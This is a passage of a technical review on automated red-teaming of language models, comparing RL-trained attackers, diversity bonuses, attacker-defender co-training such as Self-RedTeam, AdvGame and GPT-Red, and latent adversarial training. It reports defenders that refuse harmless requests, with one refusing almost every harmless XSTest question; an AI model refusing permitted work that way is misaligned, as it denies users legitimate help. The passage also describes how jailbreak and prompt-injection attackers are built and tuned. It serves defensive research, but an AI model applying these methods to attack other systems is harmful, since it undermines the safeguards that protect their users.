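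Attack success rate alone is probably misleading, as BLEU and the oracle score were for text GANs. An attacker can raise it by repeating one trick, and a defender can lower it by refusing harmless requests. It also depends on how success is defined. When Paulus and colleagues tested their attacker, they made ten attempts at each request and counted a success if any of them worked. By that measure, an attacker whose attempts each had an independent 5% chance of working would have a success rate of about 40%. Attack success rate would be more trustworthy than this suggests if it ranked models in the same order as tests that also measured variety, helpfulness and resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

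## What happens when only the attacker is trained?

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen defender succeeds far more often than an untrained one, but usually writes a narrower range of attacks. Because the defender is frozen, changes in it can't explain the narrowing. The most likely cause is that the attacker is rewarded for successful attacks even when they repeat earlier ones. Researchers have recovered some of the lost variety by changing the reward, but the attacker then often succeeds less. Few have checked whether they could have found as many different attacks by sampling more from an untrained model.

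### Prompting, supervised learning and reinforcement learning

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) includes an early comparison. The attacker wrote questions for the defender, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier judged whether each reply was offensive.

They first prompted an attacker of the same size to write half a million questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. These 18,444 successes then supplied the data for the other methods. Few-shot prompting put five earlier questions in the attacker's prompt, favouring those that had worked. Supervised learning trained the attacker by maximum likelihood on the successful questions. Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model and minimised

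$$(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where the second term penalises moving away from that starting point. A lower $w$ gives the reward more influence. In the table, lower Self-BLEU means more variety.

| Attacker | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280B, prompted without examples | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| 280B, prompted with examples | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
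| 280B, supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| 280B, reinforcement learning, $w = 0.4$ | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| 280B, reinforcement learning, $w = 0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| 280B, reinforcement learning, $w = 0.3$ | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| 7B, prompted with the most successful examples | 13.4% | 33.7 | 79.1% |
| People paid to provoke a chatbot | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Lowering $w$ from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the same word. The researchers could trade success for variety by adjusting the KL penalty, but none of the three settings produced both a high success rate and varied questions.

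The 7B attacker succeeded almost as often as the mildest reinforcement-learning attacker and asked much more varied questions, with one-fortieth of the parameters and no training. It only needed a large pool of earlier questions to choose examples from. However, 36% of its questions were offensive, compared with 14% for the reinforcement-learning attacker, so it may have found easier failures. No prompted attacker came close to a success rate of 42%.

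### Where the narrowing starts

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause by recording every attack in a run with a frozen defender. In each iteration, a 14B attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. GRPO then updated the attacker, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Tava measured variety as the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request, divided by the untrained attacker's average. This ratio fell to 0.50 after 12 iterations and was 0.52 after 24, while the share of successful attacks rose from 4% to 67%. In a parallel run where the defender also learned, variety fell later but ended at a similar level.

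In the first 12 iterations of the frozen run, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, with an average distance between them that was 79% to 92% of the average for all attacks. New attacks that most resembled an earlier success also worked 13.5 percentage points more often than the others. GRPO makes successful attacks more likely, so the next batch contains more attacks like them, and these succeed more often in turn. In the last four iterations, 80% to 92% of attacks shared the same four-word opening. The attacker had largely stopped writing attacks with other openings, even though these still worked 47% of the time late in training, compared with 60% for the common one.

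The peakiness effect described earlier is an unlikely explanation, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a constant reward would change nothing. But Tava did not test the proposed cause by changing the reward, and ran each condition only once. Two runs with identical settings for the first two iterations already differed by 0.16 in variety by the end of the second. We can be more confident that attackers lose variety when their opponent is fixed, which Perez and colleagues also observed, than we can be about the cause.

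### Entropy and novelty bonuses

If the reward ignores repetition, one remedy is to pay for novelty. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained an attacker $\rho$ with the objective

$$\max_\rho \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \lambda_E \log \rho(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R(y)$ measures how toxic the defender's answer is, and the second term is an entropy bonus that rewards prompts the attacker rarely writes. The two novelty bonuses $B_i$ are the prompt's negative Self-BLEU and its negative embedding similarity, both computed against every prompt written earlier in training.

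Entropy alone isn't enough to make an attacker find new prompts, because it can choose at random among the same old ones. A novelty bonus shrinks each time the attacker repeats itself, so the reward changes during training even though the defender does not. The bonus therefore partly replaces the adapting discriminator in a GAN.

When the defender was a small model completing film reviews, the bonuses increased variety without clearly reducing the attacker's success. Against two instruction-following models, they increased both variety and success. In an ablation on the film-review task, the entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety on the embedding measure and left Self-BLEU unchanged.

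Hong and colleagues also varied the KL weight and the training temperature of ordinary reinforcement learning. Changing either could add variety, but no KL weight matched the new method on both success and variety, and even a temperature of 2.0 produced less variety than the new method. The temperature experiment is close to a temperature sweep, except that they trained a new attacker at each temperature instead of sampling one attacker at several temperatures.

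Their measures have two weaknesses. The measures pool all the prompts written during training, so an attacker that moved from one narrow habit to another would look varied, much like a GAN that cycles through modes. Pooling makes sense for collecting test cases, but it doesn't show that the final attacker is varied. The measures also use the same two kinds of similarity as the bonuses.

The classifier used as the judge may also have overstated the method's success. Against a safety-trained Llama 2 model, the method found 196 prompts whose answers the classifier scored as toxic. In many of the published examples, the model wrongly dismissed a harmless question as meaningless or impossible, so some of these successes look like classifier errors.

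### Sampling in proportion to reward

Instead of maximising the average reward, which favours repeating the best attack, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. They used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method for learning to sample from such a distribution. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) adopts the same objective for the same reason. In Lee and colleagues' version, the reward is

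$$R(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y\left[\log c(x,y)\right]\right) \rho_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $c$ is a classifier's probability that the defender's answer is toxic. The second factor favours prompts that the starting model considers natural. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \left(\log \frac{Z\,\rho(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2$$

with a learned constant $Z$. The loss is zero for every prompt only when $\rho(x) = R(x)/Z$, which is the proportional distribution.

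Suppose two equally natural kinds of attack get toxicity probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the attacker should use the first kind 62% of the time and the second 38%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio becomes $(0.8/0.5)^{10}$, or about 110 to 1, so the method can still produce a very narrow attacker.

When $\gamma = 1$, the target has the same form as the earlier formula for the best attacker under a KL penalty, with $\log c$ as the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets that formula as updating a prior, the starting model, using the reward. The two methods can therefore have the same target distribution, and any advantage of the GFlowNet would have to come from how training approaches it. An ordinary policy gradient learns from the attacker's current prompts, so once the attacker stops writing a kind of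 attack, that kind gets no further reward. The GFlowNet loss works with prompts from any source. Lee and colleagues mixed stored prompts with new ones sampled at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.

They found it hard to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Three of their example prompts scored close to the maximum for toxicity, but the logarithm of the naturalness factor ranged from −26 to −88, so one of them had a far higher total reward than the others. They therefore added a second stage. They kept every prompt that passed fixed thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then trained the original model on these prompts by maximum likelihood, giving each equal weight. This stage took less than 5% of the training time.

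Lee and colleagues report that the resulting attacks were more varied and effective than those from other methods, and that many also worked on models not used in training. The system used reinforcement learning to explore possible attacks, but trained the final attacker by maximum likelihood on a fixed collection.

### Separate goals and repeated attempts

Beutel and colleagues took part of the burden of variety away from the attacker. A language model first produces a long list of specific goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker receives one goal at a time and makes several attempts at it, with the reward

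$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

The second factor, used only on the first attempt, keeps the attack close to an example written for that goal. The third, used on later attempts, is one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. The factors are multiplied, so a very low value for any one of them keeps the product low. The full version removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goals before measuring similarity, so it compares only the style of the attacks.

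They trained three attackers per method against GPT-4 Turbo. Diversity here is based on embedding distance, and higher is better.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity bonuses | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals, single attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
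| Generated goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, rewarded for style diversity | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method succeeded 17 percentage points less often than ordinary reinforcement learning, but its attacks were much more varied. The curiosity attacker's success rate varied between runs, with a reported spread of ±42 points. Its attacks also looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though the diversity scores had improved.

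Success in this table means that a general moderation classifier flagged the defender's answer. The attackers trained with several attempts achieved their assigned goals only 3% of the time, and the single-attempt version 15%. They had mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier and ignore the goal. In a second experiment, on prompt injections, success depended only on achieving the goal. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting, and kept nearly all the overall diversity (0.20 against 0.23). Generated goals therefore seem to preserve variety best when the attacker must pursue them to earn a reward.

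Each row of the table shows one point on the trade-off between success and variety. Beutel and colleagues tested every attacker at a temperature of zero, so we don't know how much variety ordinary reinforcement learning would have recovered at a higher temperature before its success fell to 79%.

### Variety of words, styles or topics

An attacker can earn a diversity bonus without finding new weaknesses. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that several reinforcement-learning attackers earned theirs by rewording a few strategies, and that their estimated coverage of unfamiliar attacks stopped improving during training. The choice of diversity measure can also hide a loss of variety. In Tava's runs, the overlap of three-word sequences between attacks hardly changed, while the embedding distance in the frozen run fell by half.

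Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, measured the variety of harmful topics instead. They took embeddings $\phi$ from a safety classifier, which has learned to distinguish kinds of harm, and compared each prompt and its answer with the $k$ most similar pairs:

$$D_{\text{topic}} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos(\phi, \phi_j)$$

The measure was checked on existing collections of attacks. Sets with one template and many topics scored 0.11 to 0.15, while sets with many templates and one topic scored 0.03 to 0.05. With an ordinary sentence embedding, two of the three single-topic sets got the higher scores.

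CALM, an earlier attacker, has an exploration bonus for individual tokens. In an illustration with attacks on GPT-4o, its wording was more varied than that of plain reinforcement learning (0.21 against 0.15), but its topics were less varied (0.011 against 0.021). RedTopic scored 0.22 for wording and 0.139 for topics. RedTopic's reward combines toxicity and topic diversity through a harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, so the attacker earns a high reward only when both are high. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.18, whereas two scores of 0.5 give 0.5.

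Ding and colleagues report an improvement of more than 50% on measures that combine success with diversity. A combined score doesn't show how much success the attacker lost by covering more topics. They also trained RedTopic on the same topic measure they used to evaluate it, although five separate judges voted on whether its attacks had succeeded.

### Was the prompted attacker given a fair chance?

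A text generator should write well every time, but a red team can discard attacks that fail. A low success rate therefore means the red team needs more attempts, but it doesn't make the resulting collection of attacks worse. At the rates Perez and colleagues measured, collecting 1,000 successes would take about 27,000 questions from the prompted attacker and 2,400 from the most successful trained one. The trained attacker's successes would include many near-duplicates, and its training also takes computation. It would be more useful to compare how many distinct successes each attacker produces for the same total computation, which Perez and colleagues did not do.

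Hong and colleagues did evaluate large pools of prompts, but their prompted attacker was the smallest GPT-2, which was not trained to follow instructions. Beutel and colleagues gave their prompted attacker ten attempts per goal at a temperature of zero, which suppresses the randomness that makes repeated sampling useful.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) compared the diversity of successful attacks only, which suits this purpose better. Reinforcement learning made the attacker more effective, but the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied on average than those of the best of the trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, the more successful tended to be more varied, so success and variety need not conflict. Adding a diversity reward improved both success and variety in some runs but caused other runs to collapse.

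Training the attacker becomes more useful as the defender's failures become rarer. If the defender fails once in 2,000 attempts, a prompted attacker would need about two million samples to find 1,000 successful attacks, and it might never generate some of the attacks that work. A trained attacker could find as many with far fewer samples, provided it received enough early rewards to start learning.

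## What happens when attacker and defender are trained together?

In three studies from 2025 and 2026, defenders that trained alongside an attacker resisted far more attacks than before. It is less clear that the attacker had to keep learning. Only one of the studies also trained a defender on fixed data, and this produced most of the same improvement even though the data seems to have contained no attacks. Co-training also didn't reliably keep the attacks varied. OpenAI's attackers still often settled on a narrow range of attacks against a single learning defender, and varied their attacks more against many.

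### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues train a single language model to play both attacker and defender, in a system called Self-RedTeam. In each round, the model rewrites a seed request as an attack and then answers it. The model reasons before each move, and neither role has access to the other's reasoning. A classifier then judges whether the attack is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

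The defender earns rewards for giving a harmless answer, for refusing a harmful prompt, and for answering a harmless prompt. It loses the same amounts for the opposite results. The attacker's reward for each result is the negative of the defender's. The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the seed's intent, and both roles earn a reward for using the right format.

Because the same weights learn from opposite rewards, Liu and colleagues standardise the rewards separately for each role, which they found critical. Suppose the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets −1, and the defender wins 90% of rounds. Standardising across both roles leaves these rewards unchanged, because their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. Across the attacker's rounds alone, the average is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so a successful attack scores 3.0 and a failed one −0.33. Each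 rare success therefore affects the attacker's training more than each failure.

The equilibrium theorem described earlier is weaker in practice because its proof treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed. A real defender samples its answers, and the argument then shows only that the average score for each prompt is at least zero. For a prompt the attacker never uses, the proof does not rule out a defender that gives a harmful answer (−1) one time in ten and a good answer (0.5) otherwise, since its average score would be 0.35.

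The theorem also leaves out the rewards for format and faithful rewriting. Liu and colleagues treat these as limits on the strategies each side may use, so the guarantee covers only attackers that stay within them. Training enforces the limits with finite penalties, so the guarantee is approximate even in theory.

Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that the shared model may refuse to attack at all. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did refuse about 25% of requests to write an attack, while Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less. The Llama defender still became safer.

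AdvGame, the system that Paulus and colleagues built, uses two separate models. Each generates its training text from a running average of its own recent weights:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\bar\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_t$$

With a small $\gamma$, the average changes more slowly than the current weights $\theta_t$, so neither model faces sudden changes in its opponent. Paulus and colleagues report that this made training significantly more stable. Averaging also suits DPO, which can learn from slightly out-of-date text.

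Their analysis also helps explain the attacker's role. If the defender could learn a separate answer for every prompt, its best answer to one prompt would not depend on how often the attacker wrote that prompt. The attacker matters because training can't cover every prompt, so something has to select which ones the defender is trained on. In principle, a good fixed collection of attacks could serve the same purpose.

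### Separate models that take turns

Bullwinkel and colleagues also use two models, but train them with GRPO, which Paulus and colleagues had found unstable for this purpose. The models take turns, with ten updates to the attacker and then ten to the defender. Half of the defender's training requests are harmful, and it earns $1 - \mathcal{A}$ on these, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the attack reward described earlier. The other half are harmless requests, for which the reward is

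$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{a\,d}{100}$$

Here $a$ and $d$ are the judge's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how well the answer addresses the request and how detailed it is. A refusal scores near zero.

The attacker gets one reward for the defender's answer and another for its own prompt. If the two are added directly, the prompt reward can outweigh the answer reward, which is more important. Suppose one attack scores 0.02 for the answer and 0.9 for the prompt, while another scores 0.06 and 0.3. With the prompt reward at half weight, the totals are 0.47 and 0.21, so the less successful attack gets the higher total. Bullwinkel and colleagues standardise each reward within the group before adding them. The answer scores become −1 and 1, the prompt scores 1 and −1, and the totals −0.5 and 0.5, so the more successful attack gets the higher total.

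They also trained attackers to hold conversations of up to three turns. The attacker reads each reply before writing its next message, and each turn has its own reward, which makes it easier to learn which message helped. In tests of up to five turns, a 14B attacker obtained harmful answers from GPT-4.1 for 91% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The untrained model reached 60% under the same conditions, and an attacker trained to write a single message reached 79.5%. But GPT-4.1 was not trained in these runs, and the study's co-trained defenders were trained only against single messages.

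All the defenders in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B. The first four columns give the share of existing attack prompts that drew a harmful answer. XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound unsafe, and its column gives the share that the defender answered.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
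| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| GRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| GRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

Training against the stronger attacker made the defender safer, but it also made the defender refuse more harmless requests. On WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which resemble attacks, the defender answered 99.2% before training, 95.6% after training with the 7B attacker, and 88.8% after training with the 14B one. AdvGame was safest overall but answered fewer of the XSTest questions.

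Comparisons between the systems are shaky. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame figures from the AdvGame paper, which gives Self-RedTeam an XSTest score of 82.8%, but Liu and colleagues report 96.0% for their own Qwen2.5-7B defender.

In an ablation with three runs per version, attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 32.1% when the attacker started without prior training, compared with 21.8% for the full recipe. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that an untrained attacker nearly always fails, so the defender's rewards hardly vary and the defender learns little from them. This fits the expectation that learning suffers when one side is far ahead, but the standard deviation without prior training was 16.9 points. Shortening each turn from ten updates to one raised attack success on WildJailbreak only to 22.9%. Every version trained stably, so the schedule seems to matter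 less here than it did for SeqGAN.

The study doesn't show whether co-training beats training the two models separately, because it includes no defender trained against the finished attacker or on a saved collection of its attacks. It also didn't test the finished defenders against people or automated attackers that could adapt to them.

### GPT-Red's self-play loop

OpenAI's GPT-Red applies co-training mainly to prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues describe a loop in which an attacker trains at the same time as a group of defenders:

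1. Choose a task, a defender, a goal for the attack, and one piece of untrusted content that the attacker may edit.
2. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and read the results. Discard these trial runs when training the defender.
3. Check the attacker's final version, and give it a reward of zero if it breaks the rules.
4. Insert a valid attack and let the defender continue its task.
5. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted the attack and completed the task.
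6. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

Testing drafts makes rewards less sparse. Suppose one draft in 500 works reliably, as in the earlier example, and the attacker can test 50 independent drafts before it submits one. It then finds a working attack 9.5% of the time. About 80% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success, compared with 3% without testing. Revising drafts based on earlier results can raise the success rate further. Wallace and colleagues found that a frozen attacker succeeded more often with sequential revision than with the same number of independent attempts.

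In their controlled experiments, the attacker started as an internal model trained to be helpful without safety refusals, and the defender started as a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. They compared defenders trained against three attackers: a frozen prompted model, the same kind of model that could also test its drafts, and an attacker that learned by self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to held-out direct prompt injections.

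This is evidence that a learning attacker provides better training than a frozen one, but not that it provides better training than fixed data. Wallace and colleagues also don't report matching total computation, and a learning attacker uses more of it.

### Does a changing defender keep attacks varied?

Liu and colleagues compared their self-play attacker with one trained against a frozen defender. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each into 35 known strategies. With the frozen defender, 86% of the attacks used the same main strategy, while in self-play the most common one accounted for 30%. They summarised the spread as an effective number of strategies:

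$$2^H, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of attacks that use strategy $k$. Five equally common strategies give a value of 5. The result was 1.9 with the frozen defender and 4.6 in self-play. The attacker facing the frozen defender also preserved the seed's intent in only about 60% of its attacks late in training, so it was partly succeeding by changing the task.

But a changing defender can't fully explain the difference. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from self-play, that version produced the least varied attacks of the three, even though the defender was still learning. In Tava's experiment, described earlier, a learning defender delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. In preliminary runs by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker facing one learning defender also often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

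One possible reason is that a strategy keeps earning reward until the defender learns to resist it. The attacker can use one strategy until it stops working and then switch, like a GAN generator that cycles through modes. In GPT-Red's controlled runs, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. However, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender, so the attacker was adding to its skills rather than cycling through the same ones.

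Wallace and colleagues got more variety by using many defenders. Suppose one attack works 60% of the time on every defender, but each defender also has its own weakness that can be exploited 90% of the time. An attacker that can test drafts will succeed more often by finding each defender's weakness than by always using the general attack. The researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender.

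The nine defenders were frozen, so this experiment is better evidence for training against a varied group of opponents than for co-training. It also had no matching run with a single defender. Still, the result differs from ScratchGAN's, where neither past opponents nor ensembles helped. ScratchGAN's discriminators all judged the same kind of text, whereas OpenAI chose defenders that were robust to different attacks.

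Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that GRPO narrowed the attacker's range of attacks. With the defender frozen, they tried two ways of keeping the attacker's token choices more random. An entropy bonus lowered Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.30, but attack success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the extra variety was mostly in wording. A larger bonus made the text incoherent. The other method, which adjusts how strongly each token's update changes entropy, made almost no difference to attack success or variety. They concluded that the attacker needs a reward for using different strategies. They suspect that narrow attacks are why their defenders did relatively poorly on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks unlike those in training.

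### How much did co-training add to fixed data?

Of the three studies, only the one by Liu and colleagues directly compares self-play with training on fixed data. The table shows attack success rates, again as the share of test prompts that drew a harmful answer. Each cell lists fixed data first, then self-play. Both versions also trained by maximum likelihood on ordinary helpful answers, to preserve their conversational ability.

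| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.0 / 24.5 | 65.5 / 53.9 | 32.8 / 33.0 | 19.3 / 17.8 | 98.5 / 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2 / 17.9 | 56.6 / 48.9 | 21.4 / 22.2 | 15.9 / 16.1 | 99.2 / 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.2 / 8.0 | 50.5 / 37.2 | 10.4 / 10.6 | 8.4 / 6.4 | 98.8 / 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 / 9.4 | 25.9 / 21.4 | 23.0 / 23.9 | 13.7 / 14.4 | 94.1 / 93.6 |
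| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 25.1 / 13.8 | 43.2 / 24.0 | 45.2 / 39.6 | 26.0 / 22.1 | 89.4 / 80.6 |

Self-play did better than fixed data for all five models on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak. Fixed data was very slightly ahead for four models on DAN and for two on HarmBench. Small differences mean little here, because the standard deviation on WildJailbreak was about 8 points across eight saved versions of the Llama model without refusals.

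Self-play's clearest advantage was on WildJailbreak, the test most similar to the training data because the training requests came from the same collection. Even there, training on fixed data achieved between 64% and 90% of self-play's improvement over the original model. The self-play defenders also answered fewer harmless prompts in every case, so some of their extra safety may have come from refusing more often in general.

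The fixed data was probably a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues took 26,000 plainly worded requests from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. The self-play attacker rewrote half of them, while the fixed-data defender seems to have trained on all of them unchanged. The researchers could have trained a defender on WildJailbreak's ready-made attacks, but they kept those for testing. They could also have saved the self-play attacker's prompts and trained a new defender on them. Without either comparison, we can't tell whether the self-play defender benefited from an opponent that adapted to it or just from seeing attacks.

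Computation was not equal either. Without the additional maximum-likelihood training, self-play took about 45% longer than the fixed-data version. With it, both versions took almost the same time for Llama-3.1-8B, but self-play took about 15% longer for Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and colleagues don't describe tuning the fixed-data version separately.

They did test the finished defenders against three automated methods that adapt their attacks to the model. For Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate on harmful requests fell from 76% to 66% for a multi-turn method, and from 21.8% to 10.8% and 17.0% to 10.5% for two single-turn methods. These tests compared the self-play defenders only with the original models, so they don't show how a defender trained on fixed data would have done.

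More varied attacks also didn't always produce a safer defender. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, yet its Qwen2.5-14B defender was safer than the full method's on all four tests in the table. A Llama-3.1-8B defender trained the same way answered only 53% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98% before training.

### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 come from a different process than its controlled self-play experiments. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a group of earlier models, using about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's ordinary training. Wallace and colleagues don't describe GPT-Red continuing to learn from GPT-5.6 during this stage, so the process is closer to training on a large new collection of attacks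 than to co-training.

OpenAI measured all the results itself. For one test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on datasets and a whole area of work, agentic coding, that they had left out of this training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on every held-out test and 89% on the best one. Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

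In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked several OpenAI models in scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. On average, fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. This was a harder test than replaying old attacks, because the scenarios were new to GPT-5.6 and GPT-Red could test its drafts. But GPT-Red had also written GPT-5.6's training attacks, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red tends to miss.

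GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. The people who wrote those attacks had no access to GPT-5.6, so they couldn't revise the ones that failed against it. None of the three studies recruited people to attack its finished defenders.

The results don't isolate GPT-Red's contribution. On a set of direct prompt injections from one specialised attacker, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6, but the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI hasn't published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, or for one given the same amount of training on other attacks. Wallace and colleagues say they measured excessive refusals but give no figures.

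### Changing vectors instead of words

A defender can also train against attacks that contain no words. In latent adversarial training, an algorithm makes small changes to the vectors inside the defender as it processes a harmful request, and the defender learns to answer safely anyway. In general form, this is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}_\theta(h + \delta)$$

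where $h$ is the original vector, $\delta$ is the change, $\varepsilon$ limits its size, and the loss $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is high when the defender is likely to answer harmfully. Some versions change the word embeddings, and others change vectors deeper in the network.

This is the red-team counterpart of the continuous relaxations used in text GANs. Backpropagation finds the harmful change directly, so training doesn't depend on an attacker model, sampled prompts or sparse rewards. It has a similar weakness. The changed vectors may not correspond to any text a person could write, so the defender could become cautious in response to attacks that can't occur.

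Liu and colleagues compared self-play with LLM-LAT, a latent method. The first three rows give the share of attack prompts that drew a harmful answer, and the last two give the share of harmless prompts that the defender answered.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | With self-play | With LLM-LAT | Qwen2.5-7B | With self-play | With LLM-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 19.2% | 13.8% | 86.4% | 48.4% | 22.8% |
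| DAN | 54.0% | 21.3% | 1.0% | 39.0% | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench | 25.9% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 27.8% | 16.5% | 2.5% |
| XSTest, answered | 92.4% | 94.8% | 0.4% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 55.2% |
| WildJailbreak, answered | 98.4% | 90.8% | 82.4% | 99.2% | 97.6% | 88.4% |

LLM-LAT resisted attacks better than self-play, but the Llama defender trained with it refused almost every harmless XSTest question. Yet it answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which are written to look like attacks. General caution would not produce both results, so the settings may have been a poor fit. Liu and colleagues note that this kind of method is sensitive to details such as which layers it changes, and they report only one strength of latent training for each model. Weaker training might have led to fewer refusals of harmless questions while still resisting more attacks than self-play. Testing several strengths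 would show whether this is true, much like sweeping the temperature when comparing text generators.
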